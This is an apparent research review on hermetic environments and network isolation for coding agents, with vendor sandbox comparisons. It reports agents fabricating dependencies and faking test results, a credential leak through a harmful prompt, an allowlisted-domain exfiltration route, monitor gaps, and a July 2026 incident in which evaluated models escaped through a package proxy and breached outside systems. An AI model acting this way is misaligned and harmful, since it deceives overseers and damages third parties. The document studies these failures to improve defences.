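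Li and colleagues count a project as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The table adds two stricter measures calculated from their results with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026.

| Benchmark | Projects | At least one of three attempts worked | Average for one attempt | All three worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SetupBench | 54 | 90.7% | 72.8% | 46.3% |
| Repo2Run-Bench | 420 | 94.0% | 82.3% | 61.2% |
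| Installamatic-Bench | 40 | 92.5% | 80.0% | 55.0% |
| ExecutionAgent-Bench | 50 | 80.0% | 67.3% | 46.0% |

A company needs only one good image, so the first percentage applies if the company can tell which attempt worked. Otherwise, it should expect a result closer to the average for a single attempt. A good test of the finished environment could therefore raise the success rate on SetupBench by about 18 percentage points. HerAgent takes about 21 minutes per project there and costs about $0.30, so trying again is cheap.

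The benchmarks also differ in what they count as working. Repo2Run-Bench can accept an environment in which the test software finds the tests, even if it doesn't run them. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, summarises results from *SetupX* (2026) on 100 Python projects. Of these, 90% passed a common check that looks for missing packages without running any code, but only 38% passed when the program tried to load its packages. *DeployBench* (2026) is stricter and requires the environment to run an experiment from a research paper. Matter reports that in 102 of 181 failures on DeployBench, the agent stopped too early because its own checks had not tested enough. *EnvPilot* (2026) adds that scores change over time if a benchmark doesn't fix the version of each project.

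HerAgent's result is also repeatable but not sealed, because rerunning its script may download newer packages. An overseer would still have to seal the finished container and test it offline.

### When a dependency cannot be found

Sometimes nobody can complete the environment with what is available, for example because a package is on a private server, and the agent should then say so. Matter gave existing setup agents small projects with dependencies they could not legitimately obtain. In 16 of 16 runs with SetupX's agent, the model invented a stand-in for the missing package and the tests passed. A rule in the prompt that explicitly forbade this only reduced the rate to 15 of 24 runs. The software running the agents reported most of these runs as successful.

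Matter then built a simpler harness that combined the rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. Neither of the two models tested invented a package in any of 16 runs. That is a small sample, and the same remedy needed further changes before it worked in the older harnesses. But letting an agent report that a task is impossible takes almost no effort, so anyone who asks an agent to seal a project should do it.

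Developers sometimes want stand-ins. Jain, Warner and Zhai explain in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* how Cursor used its Composer 1.5 model to prepare the environments in which it trained Composer 2. One agent proposes ten commands that should work in a correct setup, and another has to make three of them work, inventing files, database tables or user accounts where necessary. Cursor discards the environment after five failed tries. Inventing these parts is reasonable for practice tasks, where the aim is to give the new model something to work on. But in an environment for judging `billing`, an invented payment service could hide a real fault, so the overseer needs a list of everything the agent made up.

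### How BOBA-Bench's repairs went wrong

Cuadron and Gupta let a model repair the environments for BOBA-Bench, their benchmark of chained coding requests. They began with 397 environments and tested each one, without using a model, by running the hidden tests on the developers' own changes. At the first attempt, 225 environments passed.

Cuadron and Gupta gave the other 172 to GPT-5.6-sol, which had up to 80 turns to fix each one and could edit only the Dockerfile. They accepted a repair if it passed the same test. In total, 167 passed, an apparent success rate of 97%, and they dropped the remaining five.

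An audit later exposed faked test results, and Cuadron and Gupta dropped 32 environments because of it, equal to almost a fifth of the number of accepted repairs. Keeping models out of the test did not prevent the faking, because the test ran inside an image that a model had written.

The repaired environments also did worse in later checks. Cuadron and Gupta's count of the release, which seems to predate a final cut of 14, includes 200 of the 225 environments that passed without repair but only 94 of the 167 repaired ones. Some were dropped for reasons unrelated to the repairs, such as unclear task descriptions. Even so, projects that are hard to set up may still cause problems after a repair, so an overseer has good reason to examine them more closely.

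### The environment needs its own audit

Suppose the company has an agent build the `billing` image and then uses that image to judge the agent's patches. If the image makes failing tests appear to pass, none of the later results can be trusted. A second model could inspect the image, but then someone has to check that model's reliability. The final check has to come from a person, or from a test that neither the image nor a model can influence.

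Large training collections are especially exposed to this circularity. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to build 807,693 environments and write the test script for each one. A script had to fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code, but some scripts met this condition without running the program. In a trial on 320 tasks, 85.0% of the environments built by Claude Opus 4.5 met the condition, and only 77.8% did so by running the code. Chen and colleagues have a model look for such scripts while the agent is still working, so that the agent can try again. However, the same model builds the environments and inspects the scripts, so it may overlook its own kinds of mistake.

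They also built an agent to judge the overall quality of the finished tasks, and it agreed with human judgments 78.7% of the time. If it were equally accurate across the whole collection, it would misjudge about 172,000 environments. That error rate may be tolerable for training, where a model can learn from imperfect examples, but not for deciding whether to release a particular patch.

Tests that don't use a model scale much better, since they need only computer time. They require a known correct fix and must run where the image can't alter the result. Cuadron and Gupta introduced their separate grading container in response to the audit, and another 20 chains failed their first test in it. The grading container starts from the same image as the agent's container, so it protects the grader from the coding agent but not from whoever built the image. To guard against the image's builder,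 the grader uses its own copies of the tests and records the results itself.

Cuadron and Gupta tested the new grader on 20 deliberate attempts to cheat and five unusual but legitimate submissions. It gave every attempt to cheat a zero and accepted every legitimate submission. Such tests are easy to repeat whenever the grader changes, but they cover only the tricks that somebody has thought of.

Human review is better at finding new problems but much harder to scale. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 on computing to build 45,320 environments for *daVinci-Env*, or about $20 each. They spent another $576,000 on trial runs and selection and kept about 9,000 environments, for a total of roughly $160 per environment kept. Engineers spent about two hours on each disputed task in SWE-bench Pro. At that rate, checking all 45,320 environments would take one person some 90,000 hours, or 50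 years of full-time work.

Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If a share *f* of the environments is faulty and reviewers recognise every fault they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 19% of environments were faulty, as in BOBA-Bench's repairs, a sample of 20 would include at least one faulty environment about 99% of the time. Checking the sample would take 40 hours at two hours per environment. If only 1% were faulty, a sample of that size would include none of them 82% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a method of building environments is unsound, but it can't certify each environment. Cuadron and Gupta had prepared a human review of 80 requests but not carried it out when they wrote their paper, and it covers the task descriptions rather than the images.

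The company has an easier job because it needs only one image for `billing`. A developer can read the Dockerfile and ask about anything that exists only to make a test pass. The late-fee bug has no known fix yet, so the company can check the image with a bug it has already fixed. Using a grader that the agent did not write, someone can put the old bug back, confirm that the relevant test fails in the new image, then restore the fix and confirm that the test passes. A program can repeat this check whenever the company updates the image, so the developer needs to read only the changes to the Dockerfile and the package list.

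## What do agents lose without open network access?

An agent fixing a bug in a well-prepared container loses very little without open network access, but one that has to install a library, learn a new interface or call a live service can fail outright unless someone has supplied what it needs beforehand. Few experiments have compared the same agents on the same tasks with and without open access, and part of the measured loss occurs because agents can no longer copy published answers.

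### Bug fixes in a prepared repository

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Dan and colleagues let agents reach nothing but their model, Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%). The closed network seems to have hindered it very little, but these bug-fixing tasks are unusually easy to do offline. Each is a past change to an existing project, with a stored image that already holds nearly everything the project needs. Each task was solved offline by at least one tested system, so none is impossible without a network. Dan and colleagues also added missing facts to five of the instructions, such as the exact version of a dependency or a warning that there was no network. They discarded 89 tasks, mostly because of faulty tests or grading, so that number doesn't show how much work needs the internet.

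Suppose an agent can do a share *k* of a company's tasks with what is in the container, succeeds at a share *r* of those, and fails all the others. Then

overall success rate = k × r

SWE-Bench Pro V2 measures *r* on tasks where *k* is 1. If *k* were 0.7 at the company that owns `billing`, an agent as good as Opus 5 would finish about 70% of its work there. There seems to be no published estimate of *k* for everyday commercial programming.

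Liu and Han similarly dropped eight of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests call a public web service. All eight come from `requests`, a Python library for communicating with websites. One of their three harnesses downloads its file-search program the first time an agent searches, so its search tools failed offline until Liu and Han preinstalled the program. Faults like this one make isolation look more disruptive than it is, since they need fixing only once.

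Jain's strict runs, in which agents could reach only package registries, give some idea of how much agents lose when fixing bugs. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, all 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists scored lower under the strict setup. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its highest setting, while Opus 4.6 lost only 0.3. If these tasks often required online documentation, Opus 4.6's score should have dropped substantially too. Losing legitimate help therefore probably lowered scores by about a point, and most of Opus 4.8's larger drop probably came from answers it could no longer look up. This is a rough inference, because a newer model may also make better use of documentation.

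More background information doesn't seem to help coding agents much. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) evaluated 288 runs by two agents on 17 real tasks and found that giving the agents a file about the project did not measurably affect whether their code was correct. When the agents failed, it was usually because they implemented the change badly, and rarely because they lacked a fact about the repository.

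### Adding and upgrading libraries

Suppose the company next asks the agent to make `billing` produce PDF invoices. None of the 200 sealed packages can do this, so the agent needs a new one.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang et al., 2026) tested coding agents with the network open and closed. Six harnesses, all using GLM-5.2, attempted two JavaScript tasks ten times under each setting. One task required the agent to repair and install a project's locked dependencies. With the network closed, the share of checks the agents passed fell from 90.9% to 66.4%.

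Almost all of that loss came from steps that required the network. On the 480 checks of local code, the agents passed 437 with the network open and 436 with it closed. On the other 180 checks, they passed 163 with it open and 2 with it closed. The size of the overall drop therefore depends mainly on the share of checks that Zhu and colleagues gave to network steps, which was 27%. The more useful result is that the agents did the rest of the job about as well with the network closed. In one closed run of the dependency task, the installation failed because the agent could not reach the registry, but the program passed all four checks of its own behaviour.

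The `billing` agent would probably be in the same position, able to write most of the PDF code but unable to install the library. A person could choose a library and seal it into a new image before the agent starts. If the agent needs to compare several libraries, a package proxy is more practical because nobody has to guess which ones it will try.

An agent upgrading a library offline may lack the information it needs to fix what the upgrade breaks. When a new version renames a function or changes what it returns, the code that calls it may stop working, and the explanation is usually in the library's own repository. *DepRepair* (2026) criticises earlier repair methods for looking only at the project that broke. Its benchmark attaches evidence from the library's repository to each task, and its repair method gives the model that evidence in a single call. An overseer could similarly put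 the release notes and relevant code changes into the image along with the new version, so that the agent wouldn't need to browse for them.

### How often can another source replace a blocked one?

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, such as compiling an old program or setting up a server. Its containers start with less of the necessary software than containers for bug-fixing tasks do. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) found in *Permission Denied* that the reference solutions for 36 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, about 40%, download something from the internet. Without network access, these solutions would fail unless someone had supplied the downloads in advance.

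Davidovich and colleagues then allowed access to 205 domains that developers commonly use, without adding any for particular tasks. The 36 solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the list. Even so, the network rule by itself made only one task impossible, because that task required a specific file from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. For every other blocked download, they found an equivalent on an approved site. The main registry for the statistics language R was blocked, for example, but another registry had the same packages.

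Twelve agents attempted every task three times with no restrictions, then without administrator rights, and finally with a list of allowed network destinations, a mostly read-only filesystem and further limits on privileges. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% without administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the full set of restrictions. The network list was only one part of that last step, so it probably reduced success only slightly on average. However, the list was generous and included GitHub, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can reach only their model.

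The average also obscures large cost increases on some tasks. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under each of two policies on a task that involves compiling CompCert, a C compiler. Under the full restrictions, its success rate stayed at 84%, but the median run cost 2.9 times as much. On another task, which involves training an image classifier, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. In nearly all the cases the researchers examined, the extra cost came from agents building tools from source or finding substitute data after a restriction blocked the usual way to get them.

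These detours affect the overseer as well as whoever pays for the model. Across the 82 tasks, a successful run under the full restrictions used 26% more tokens and made 14% more tool calls than a successful unrestricted run by the same agent on the same task. The overseer therefore has a longer log to read, and may also have to judge whether the substitute was acceptable. Agents rarely gave up early, and those that ran into the network restriction were refused an average of 10.5 times per run. Davidovich and colleagues had not told the agents about the restrictions, so they had to infer the rules from error messages. Listing the available sources in the prompt would probably prevent some of this, although the study did not test it.

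### Current documentation

A library may change after a model is trained, leaving the model's knowledge out of date. Schmid and McDonald (2026) tested this in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* with 117 requests for code that uses Google's Gemini models. They counted an answer as a failure if it used one of Google's outdated software development kits. Without help, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 6.8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2% of the time without help and 96.6% with a short guide and a tool for downloading documentation, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

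This gain is real in that the agent learned to use the software rather than finding a finished answer to the task. But the test doesn't show how much an agent needs the network, because Schmid and McDonald added the guide and the download tool together. The guide named the current models and kits and included sample code, which alone may have been enough for many of the requests. Later training also narrows the gap. The speaker in a talk summarised in Conffab's *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era* reported that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash passed more than 70% of the time without a guide, but still needed one to reach 90%.

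A test by Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, suggests that stored documentation can work at least as well as documentation an agent has to look for. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports that agents passed every test of new Next.js features when the project contained an 8-kilobyte index of the documentation. When agents instead had to decide to open guides, they passed at most 79% of the tests, and without explicit instructions to use the guides, they did no better than agents with no documentation.

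Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* reports March 2026 results for individual models on 21 tasks. With the stored documentation, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 71% to 100% and GPT-5.3 Codex's from 86% to 100%. Each task is worth almost five points on a test this small, and Vercel was testing its own documentation on its own product, but the direction of the results is consistent.

Next.js now ships each version's documentation inside the package, so an agent can read it without network access. Schmid and McDonald point out that an old guide left in a project can do more harm than good, and bundling the documentation helps with this too. If the package is pinned, its digest covers both the code and the documentation, and the agent reads about the version it is using.

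### Questions that nobody can anticipate

Some problems require searching because nobody knows beforehand which page will help. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes bugs that require specialist knowledge or information from another repository. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to search more, its average score rose from 48.48 to 56.65, with gains of 19.4 points on the specialist tasks and 8.9 on those involving another repository. The agent could search under both prompts and searched about 2.8 times as often under the new one, so the experiment shows the value of searching more, but not how much agents lose without any network access. As with other benchmarks based on past bugs, the gain reflects useful help only if the extra searches did not turn up the published fix.

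*OpenProblemBench* (2026) largely avoids that difficulty by using 82 open problems in the theoretical sciences, which should have no published solutions to copy. The problems are not coding tasks, but the agent, Qwen3.8-Max, worked on them in Claude Code. It solved five problems both with and without web access, but web access raised the number on which it made substantial partial progress from 59 to 68.

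That increase is hard to interpret because changing the harness made an equally large difference. With the network closed, the model made substantial partial progress on 68 problems in the OpenCode harness and 59 in Claude Code. Nine more partial results could therefore reflect useful reading or the variation that any change to the setup produces.

### Live services and new vulnerabilities

Suppose `billing` sends its invoices through a payment company, and the agent has to add refunds. Inside a closed container, the agent can call only a stand-in for the payment service. Recorded replies work only for calls that someone has made before, and a refund may be a new kind of call. Someone could instead write a simulated service from the documentation, but if they misunderstand how refunds work, the agent's code may pass every test and then fail with real customers.

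No paired experiment seems to have measured how much agents lose when they work with a simulated service instead of a live one. Zhu and colleagues simulated the services in their tasks and acknowledge that simulations do not fully reproduce real deployments. A cautious company would let the agent write the refund code offline, then have its release system try the reviewed version against the payment company's test service. The agent could not learn from the real replies while it works, and someone would have to report any failures to it.

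Without network access, an agent can't look up vulnerabilities disclosed after its image was sealed. To fix one, it needs the announcement, the list of affected versions and the repaired package. A program outside the container can watch for announcements, seal a new image and give the agent the details. If that program checks every hour and building the image takes 20 minutes, the agent could start the repair offline within 80 minutes of the announcement.

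Nobody seems to have measured the difference between online and offline agents here either. The greater danger is probably that no one is watching for announcements. An online agent wouldn't necessarily do better, since it would also need to be told to look.

### What isolation gives back

Closing the network also removes some interruptions. Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent can write only inside the project and has no network access by default, and permission requests fell by 84%.

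If the `billing` session had produced 30 requests, a typical user would have approved 28 of them. At Anthropic's average rates, the sandbox would have reduced the 30 to about five, and the agent could have worked without interruption for most of the session. Five requests are also easier to consider carefully than 30. However, we can't tell from the figures whether users examined the remaining requests more closely, or whether the five would have included the two that the user would have refused.

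Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest how much permission requests can reduce agents' performance. On two other tasks, the six harnesses passed 77.1% of checks when another AI model reviewed each request, and 95.4% when the harness approved every request automatically. The difference of 18.3 points is not far below the 24.5 points that the agents lost in the network experiment. The effect of automatic approval ranged from a gain of 44.6 points for Qwen Code to a small loss for Claude Code. An AI reviewer may also refuse more requests than a person would, so human review may reduce performance less.

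Automatic approval also made the agents far more vulnerable to attacks that Zhu and colleagues had planted in the tasks. An operator can more reasonably stop approving each command if the environment prevents commands from sending data to an outside address or changing files beyond the project. A closed network could therefore make an agent more useful overall for work that needs nothing from outside, such as the late-fee fix. No published experiment appears to have measured both the effect of losing access and the number of interruptions avoided on the same tasks.

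### Start-up time and lost workspaces

Isolation can also delay the start of a task. Anthropic compares three designs, though it gives no times in seconds. A sandbox that runs directly on the user's computer adds little delay, while a temporary container on Anthropic's servers has to start first and a full virtual machine has to boot. When the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, any failure during start-up made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside.

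Installing software in advance can remove most of the delay. *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* (Husain, 2026) describes how the financial technology company Ramp rebuilds its machine image every 30 minutes with everything installed. A new agent takes a machine that is already running, fetches the latest code and starts work in less than a second. Husain's account comes from a session by Adam Azzam, who works at Modal, a company that sells such machines. Frequent rebuilding makes oversight harder because it can produce 48 images a day. To know what an agent started with, the overseer needs the digest of its image and the revision of the code it fetched.

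The lack of a persistent workspace is harder to make up for. Anthropic's temporary containers last for one session and have no access to the user's files, which limits the damage an agent can do and the work it can take on. Husain points out that an agent may work on one task for hours or days and change its dependencies along the way. If its container disappears each evening, the agent has to reinstall those dependencies and repeat any long calculation. Saving a snapshot avoids this, but the overseer then needs a digest of each snapshot and, because snapshots preserve leftover state, a clean re-run at the end. Nobody seems to have measured how much time agents lose by starting from an empty workspace, either.

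### What can someone supply in advance?

| Task | What it needs from outside | Can someone supply it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug in a prepared repository | Usually nothing | Yes, in the sealed image |
| Add a library that someone has already chosen | The package and its dependencies | Yes, in a new image |
| Choose between several libraries | Packages to try, and information about who maintains them | Partly, through a package proxy |
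| Upgrade a library | The new version, its release notes and the relevant code changes | Yes, once someone has chosen the version |
| Use a new or changed interface | Current documentation | Yes, preferably inside the pinned package |
| Work with a public dataset or model | The exact files | Yes, if the task names them |
| Solve a problem that requires specialist knowledge | Sources that nobody can fully predict | Only in part |
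| Connect to a live service | Real replies to new kinds of request | Only a stand-in, so someone has to test the finished code online |
| Repair a newly disclosed vulnerability | The announcement and the repaired package | Not before the disclosure, but soon afterwards |
| Continue a task over several days | The agent's own earlier files | Yes, from a saved snapshot |

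## How do companies isolate their coding agents today?

The company that owns `billing` would probably buy a coding agent rather than build one, and most of the isolation would come with the product. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all restrict what their agents can reach, mainly to limit the damage an agent could do. They do less to pin the agent's inputs or make sessions repeatable. Most of these agents are isolated but not hermetic, because they can still use files, packages or web pages that nobody declared in advance.

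### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic isolates three of its products in different ways, depending on where the agent works and how well its users can judge commands.

The chat product claude.ai runs code in the temporary containers described earlier, which have no access to the user's files. The containers use gVisor, a layer of software between programs and the host's kernel.

Claude Code works on the developer's machine, where the operating system enforces its sandbox. The sandbox restricts writing and network access but lets the agent read files outside the project, so the `billing` tests' dependence on a stray settings file in the developer's home directory can go unnoticed. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce the restrictions for each command, so a tired user can approve a command that then runs without them.

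Cowork is a desktop product for office work, and Anthropic doesn't expect its users to understand shell commands. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine that can access only a settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine. The user can make the selected folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them. Anthropic later moved local add-on tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they were harder to audit inside it. Those tools now run like any other software on the user's computer.

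Anthropic relies on the environment as well as the model's judgment, and one internal exercise shows why. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Because the prompt came from the user, Claude had little basis for treating it as an attack. Blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak regardless of how the model judged the prompt.

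None of the three patterns pins a project's packages. In Claude Code, the `billing` agent would use whichever versions the developer had installed. The company could instead run Claude Code in a container, and Anthropic supplies an example container for unattended work. Claude Code also has cloud sessions. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes their setup scripts, stored environments and several levels of network access.

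### Codex's two phases

When Codex launched in May 2025, each agent worked in its own cloud container with no internet access, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI added optional internet access the following month. The programmer Simon Willison thought the approach sensible because access stayed off by default and users could limit it to chosen domains.

The cloud version of Codex now works in two phases, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In the setup phase, a script installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. Codex then removes any passwords and other secrets, disconnects the container from the internet unless the user has chosen otherwise, and starts the agent. For `billing`, the script could use a password to download a private package, and the agent would get the package without the password.

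This protects the secrets from the agent but not from the packages, whose installation scripts may have access to both secrets and an open network connection, as the npm worms did. The setup script should therefore install packages only from a lockfile with digests.

A lockfile also matters because Codex reuses prepared containers. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*, says they are stored for up to 12 hours and warns that, without lockfiles, a stored container may differ from a fresh one. Two agents could therefore get different libraries if one started just before the stored container expired and the other just after. Users can also add a maintenance script that OpenAI runs when a stored container resumes, and an overseer has to count anything the script downloads as another input.

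An overseer who wants a clean re-run elsewhere can only approximate the original container. OpenAI publishes a base image, *codex-universal*, that developers can run on their own machines, but describes it as "not an identical environment". The suggested download command also pulls the latest version rather than one fixed by a digest.

On a developer's own machine, Codex uses a sandbox much like Claude Code's. It blocks network access by default, allows writes only inside the project, and makes the git history and Codex's own settings read-only. Protecting the git history helps the overseer, who needs a trustworthy record to work out what the agent changed.

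Local Codex can search the web even with the network off. By default, its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. This reduces the agent's exposure to hostile instructions, but outside text still reaches it, and the index may change between sessions. An overseer who needs to rule out outside sources must also turn off the search tool, as Dan and colleagues did in their benchmark.

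### Copilot's firewall

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent runs on a temporary machine in GitHub Actions, a service for running automated builds and tests. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* recommends a file of setup steps that install the project's dependencies before the agent starts. Otherwise Copilot has to find and install them by trial and error, which GitHub calls slow and unreliable.

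GitHub's example file installs packages exactly as the lockfile lists them. But it uses the latest version of Ubuntu and doesn't specify which release of Node 20 to install, so both could change for a team that copied the file.

If a setup step fails, Copilot skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway. If a `billing` package fails to download, for example, the agent would start in an incomplete environment and might write code to avoid the missing package. In OpenAI's hosted agent environments, by contrast, a failed setup command prevents the agent from starting. That is safer for oversight, but it delays work whenever a registry has a brief fault. Copilot's overseers can at least see the failure in the session log, which now includes the output of custom setup steps, according to GitHub's *More visibility into Copilot coding agent sessions* (2026).

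Once the agent starts, a firewall limits its connections. By default, GitHub allows the main package registries, container registries and operating system repositories, so the agent can still install software while it works. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the page where people review the proposed change. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so reviewers don't have to search the log for them.

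GitHub lists several gaps in the firewall. It covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, so it doesn't cover setup steps or MCP servers, which are separate programs that give an agent extra tools. GitHub also warns that a sophisticated attack may get past it. The firewall doesn't work on Windows or on a customer's own machines, where the customer has to turn it off and supply other network controls.

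Copilot has stricter rules about who can accept its work. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, automated workflows don't run until someone with write permission approves them, and the person who requested a change can't approve the agent's pull request. Under that rule, the `billing` developer who assigned the task could not be its only reviewer.

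### How close is each design to hermetic?

The table describes the default settings.

| Design | What is pinned | What is isolated | What is logged | Can someone repeat the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | Anthropic describes no pinning | Code runs on Anthropic's servers, away from the user's files | Anthropic describes no separate log | Each session starts afresh, but on a machine the user doesn't control |
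| Claude Code on a developer's machine | Only what the project pins | Writing outside the project, and the network | Tool calls pass through proxies that can inspect the results | No, it depends on the developer's machine |
| Cowork virtual machine | Anthropic describes no pinning | Everything except the chosen folders and approved connections | Events that administrators can export afterwards | No, the virtual machine and the user's folder both change |
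| Codex cloud | Whatever the setup script pins | Own container, offline after setup | A work log for each task | Approximately, if the script uses a lockfile |
| Codex on a developer's machine | Only what the project pins | Writing outside the project, and the network apart from web search | A local transcript, with export to other systems turned off | No, it depends on the developer's machine |
| Copilot cloud agent | Whatever the setup steps pin | Temporary machine with a partly open network | Session log, with blocked requests in the pull request | Approximately, if the steps use a lockfile and all succeed |

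Codex cloud comes closest to a hermetic environment because someone prepares the inputs before the agent starts working offline, but the user still has to pin those inputs. A company can use any of these products for the middle steps of the seven-step procedure for `billing`, but it has to seal the image and do the clean re-run itself.

### Allowlists and package proxies

Separating setup from work, as Codex does, lets a company prepare for needs it can foresee. If the agent may need something else while it works, the company can allow access to certain domains or supply a package proxy.

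An allowlist is easy to start with, but it can permit more than its user realises. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a preset of 71 domains called "Common dependencies". Most belong to package registries and programming languages, but the preset also includes github.com and gitlab.com, where anyone can publish code. An agent that uses it could therefore look up a published fix or download unreviewed code.

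OpenAI also lets users restrict the agent to web requests that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent could still send information to a server by including it in the address of a read request.

On GitHub, an administrator can allow access to a single folder on a server instead of a whole domain, for example the part of an internal registry that holds one project's packages. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to set these rules for a whole organisation and stop individual projects from adding their own, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). By default, the rules are still set separately for each project.

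The `billing` company could use these settings to turn off GitHub's recommended list and allow only its own package proxy. The agent could then try several PDF libraries without contacting a public registry. The proxy could block releases less than a week old, and its logs would show which packages the agent requested. However, the company would have to maintain the proxy, and a fault in it could undo the isolation because the agent can reach the proxy and the proxy can reach the internet.

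OpenAI (2026) combines a short allowlist with human approval for its own staff. Codex can contact expected destinations, can't contact certain forbidden ones, and needs approval before contacting an unfamiliar domain. Staff can't override rules that administrators make mandatory. This handles unexpected needs better than a fixed list, but it brings back some of the permission requests that isolation was meant to reduce.

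### What an allowed domain permits

An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a correct allowlist can still let data out. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on the list. A malicious file could lead Claude to send a user's files to an attacker's account on those servers, and the proxy would allow it because it checked only the destination.

Anthropic now treats each allowed domain as a "capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows everything the agent could do through it, including uploading files to a stranger's account. To prevent such uploads, the company added a proxy that passes a request to Anthropic's servers only if it carries the token issued to the agent's virtual machine, so the rule now covers whose account the agent uses as well as where the data goes.

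If the company lets the `billing` agent reach a code-hosting site to download a library, the agent may also be able to publish the company's code there. Before allowing a domain, someone should ask what the most harmful request to it would be and whether the proxy could refuse it. This is much easier to assess for a service that only provides downloads than for one that also accepts uploads.

Anthropic also advises companies to be wary of parts they build themselves, because in its incidents established components such as gVisor held up while its own proxy failed. This advice seems right but too narrow, since OpenAI's July incident involved a proxy from an outside supplier. Any service that carries traffic across the boundary deserves at least as much testing as the sandbox around the agent.

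### What isolation hides

Many companies run endpoint detection software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious activity. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, their security teams asked why this software didn't show what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that isolated the agent also blocked the software from monitoring activity inside it, so the whole session appeared as one process.

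Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't equivalent to live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to work out what happened in an incident, but not to stop it in progress. Anthropic also warns that if a hostile document leads an agent to misuse a permitted service, the log will show only a successful, authorised call.

OpenAI's staff run Codex under a lighter sandbox, which leaves its activity visible to endpoint software. That software can show that a process started or a file changed, but not why, so OpenAI gives an AI triage agent the Codex logs, including the user's request, approvals and tool results. The triage agent separates ordinary behaviour and honest mistakes from cases that need attention, and the security team reviews its analysis.

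Customers don't get all of this automatically. OpenAI explains that Codex keeps transcripts on the user's own machine. Codex exports logs only if someone turns that on, and even then it hides the text of users' prompts by default, whereas OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff records them. The exported event for a tool's result includes only a snippet of the output. The overseer of `billing` would therefore need more than these events to compare a replay with the original session line by line.

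A company has good reasons to keep prompts private, since they can contain source code and personal data. But without the prompt, an overseer can't tell whether anyone asked for a change.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs that an agent was acting against its users' intentions. The monitor reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

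Monitoring complements isolation because a sandbox can only stop actions that cross its boundary. It can't prevent the `billing` agent from deleting a useful test inside the project, or distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate attempt to get around a rule. OpenAI's monitor detected agents trying to evade restrictions and upload files to the public internet, but no sabotage or long-term scheming.

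It is harder to know how much the monitor missed. OpenAI reported that the monitor caught every case that employees had noticed independently, as well as others. This is encouraging, but the test was not demanding, because employees notice only some of what agents do. The monitor and the agents may also share weaknesses because OpenAI makes both, although the company also uses other monitors, including older models. AI judges did badly in the experiments described earlier, but they had to find subtle programming mistakes, and an attempt to reach a forbidden server should be easier to recognise.

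Monitoring 99.9% of sessions would still leave about 1,000 in every million unread. These wouldn't be a random sample, because OpenAI said the gap came mainly from custom and local setups. More importantly, the figure covers only internal coding work, not every use of a model inside the company, so it didn't include the evaluations that went wrong four months later.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment through the internal package proxy and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI had the proxy for the usual reason, and also because it expected an internal copy of the packages to be more reliable than the public registries.

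These models ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products because the evaluation was meant to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in preliminary tests after the incident, the production harness and its instructions made such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. Although the incident is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary Codex sessions would behave, it strongly supports treating a package proxy as a significant exception to a closed network.

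**Package access.** OpenAI had already repaired the proxy once, after agents caused an outage on 4 July. It removed a password that many evaluations shared, blocked the faulty functions and restricted the requests agents could make. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out.

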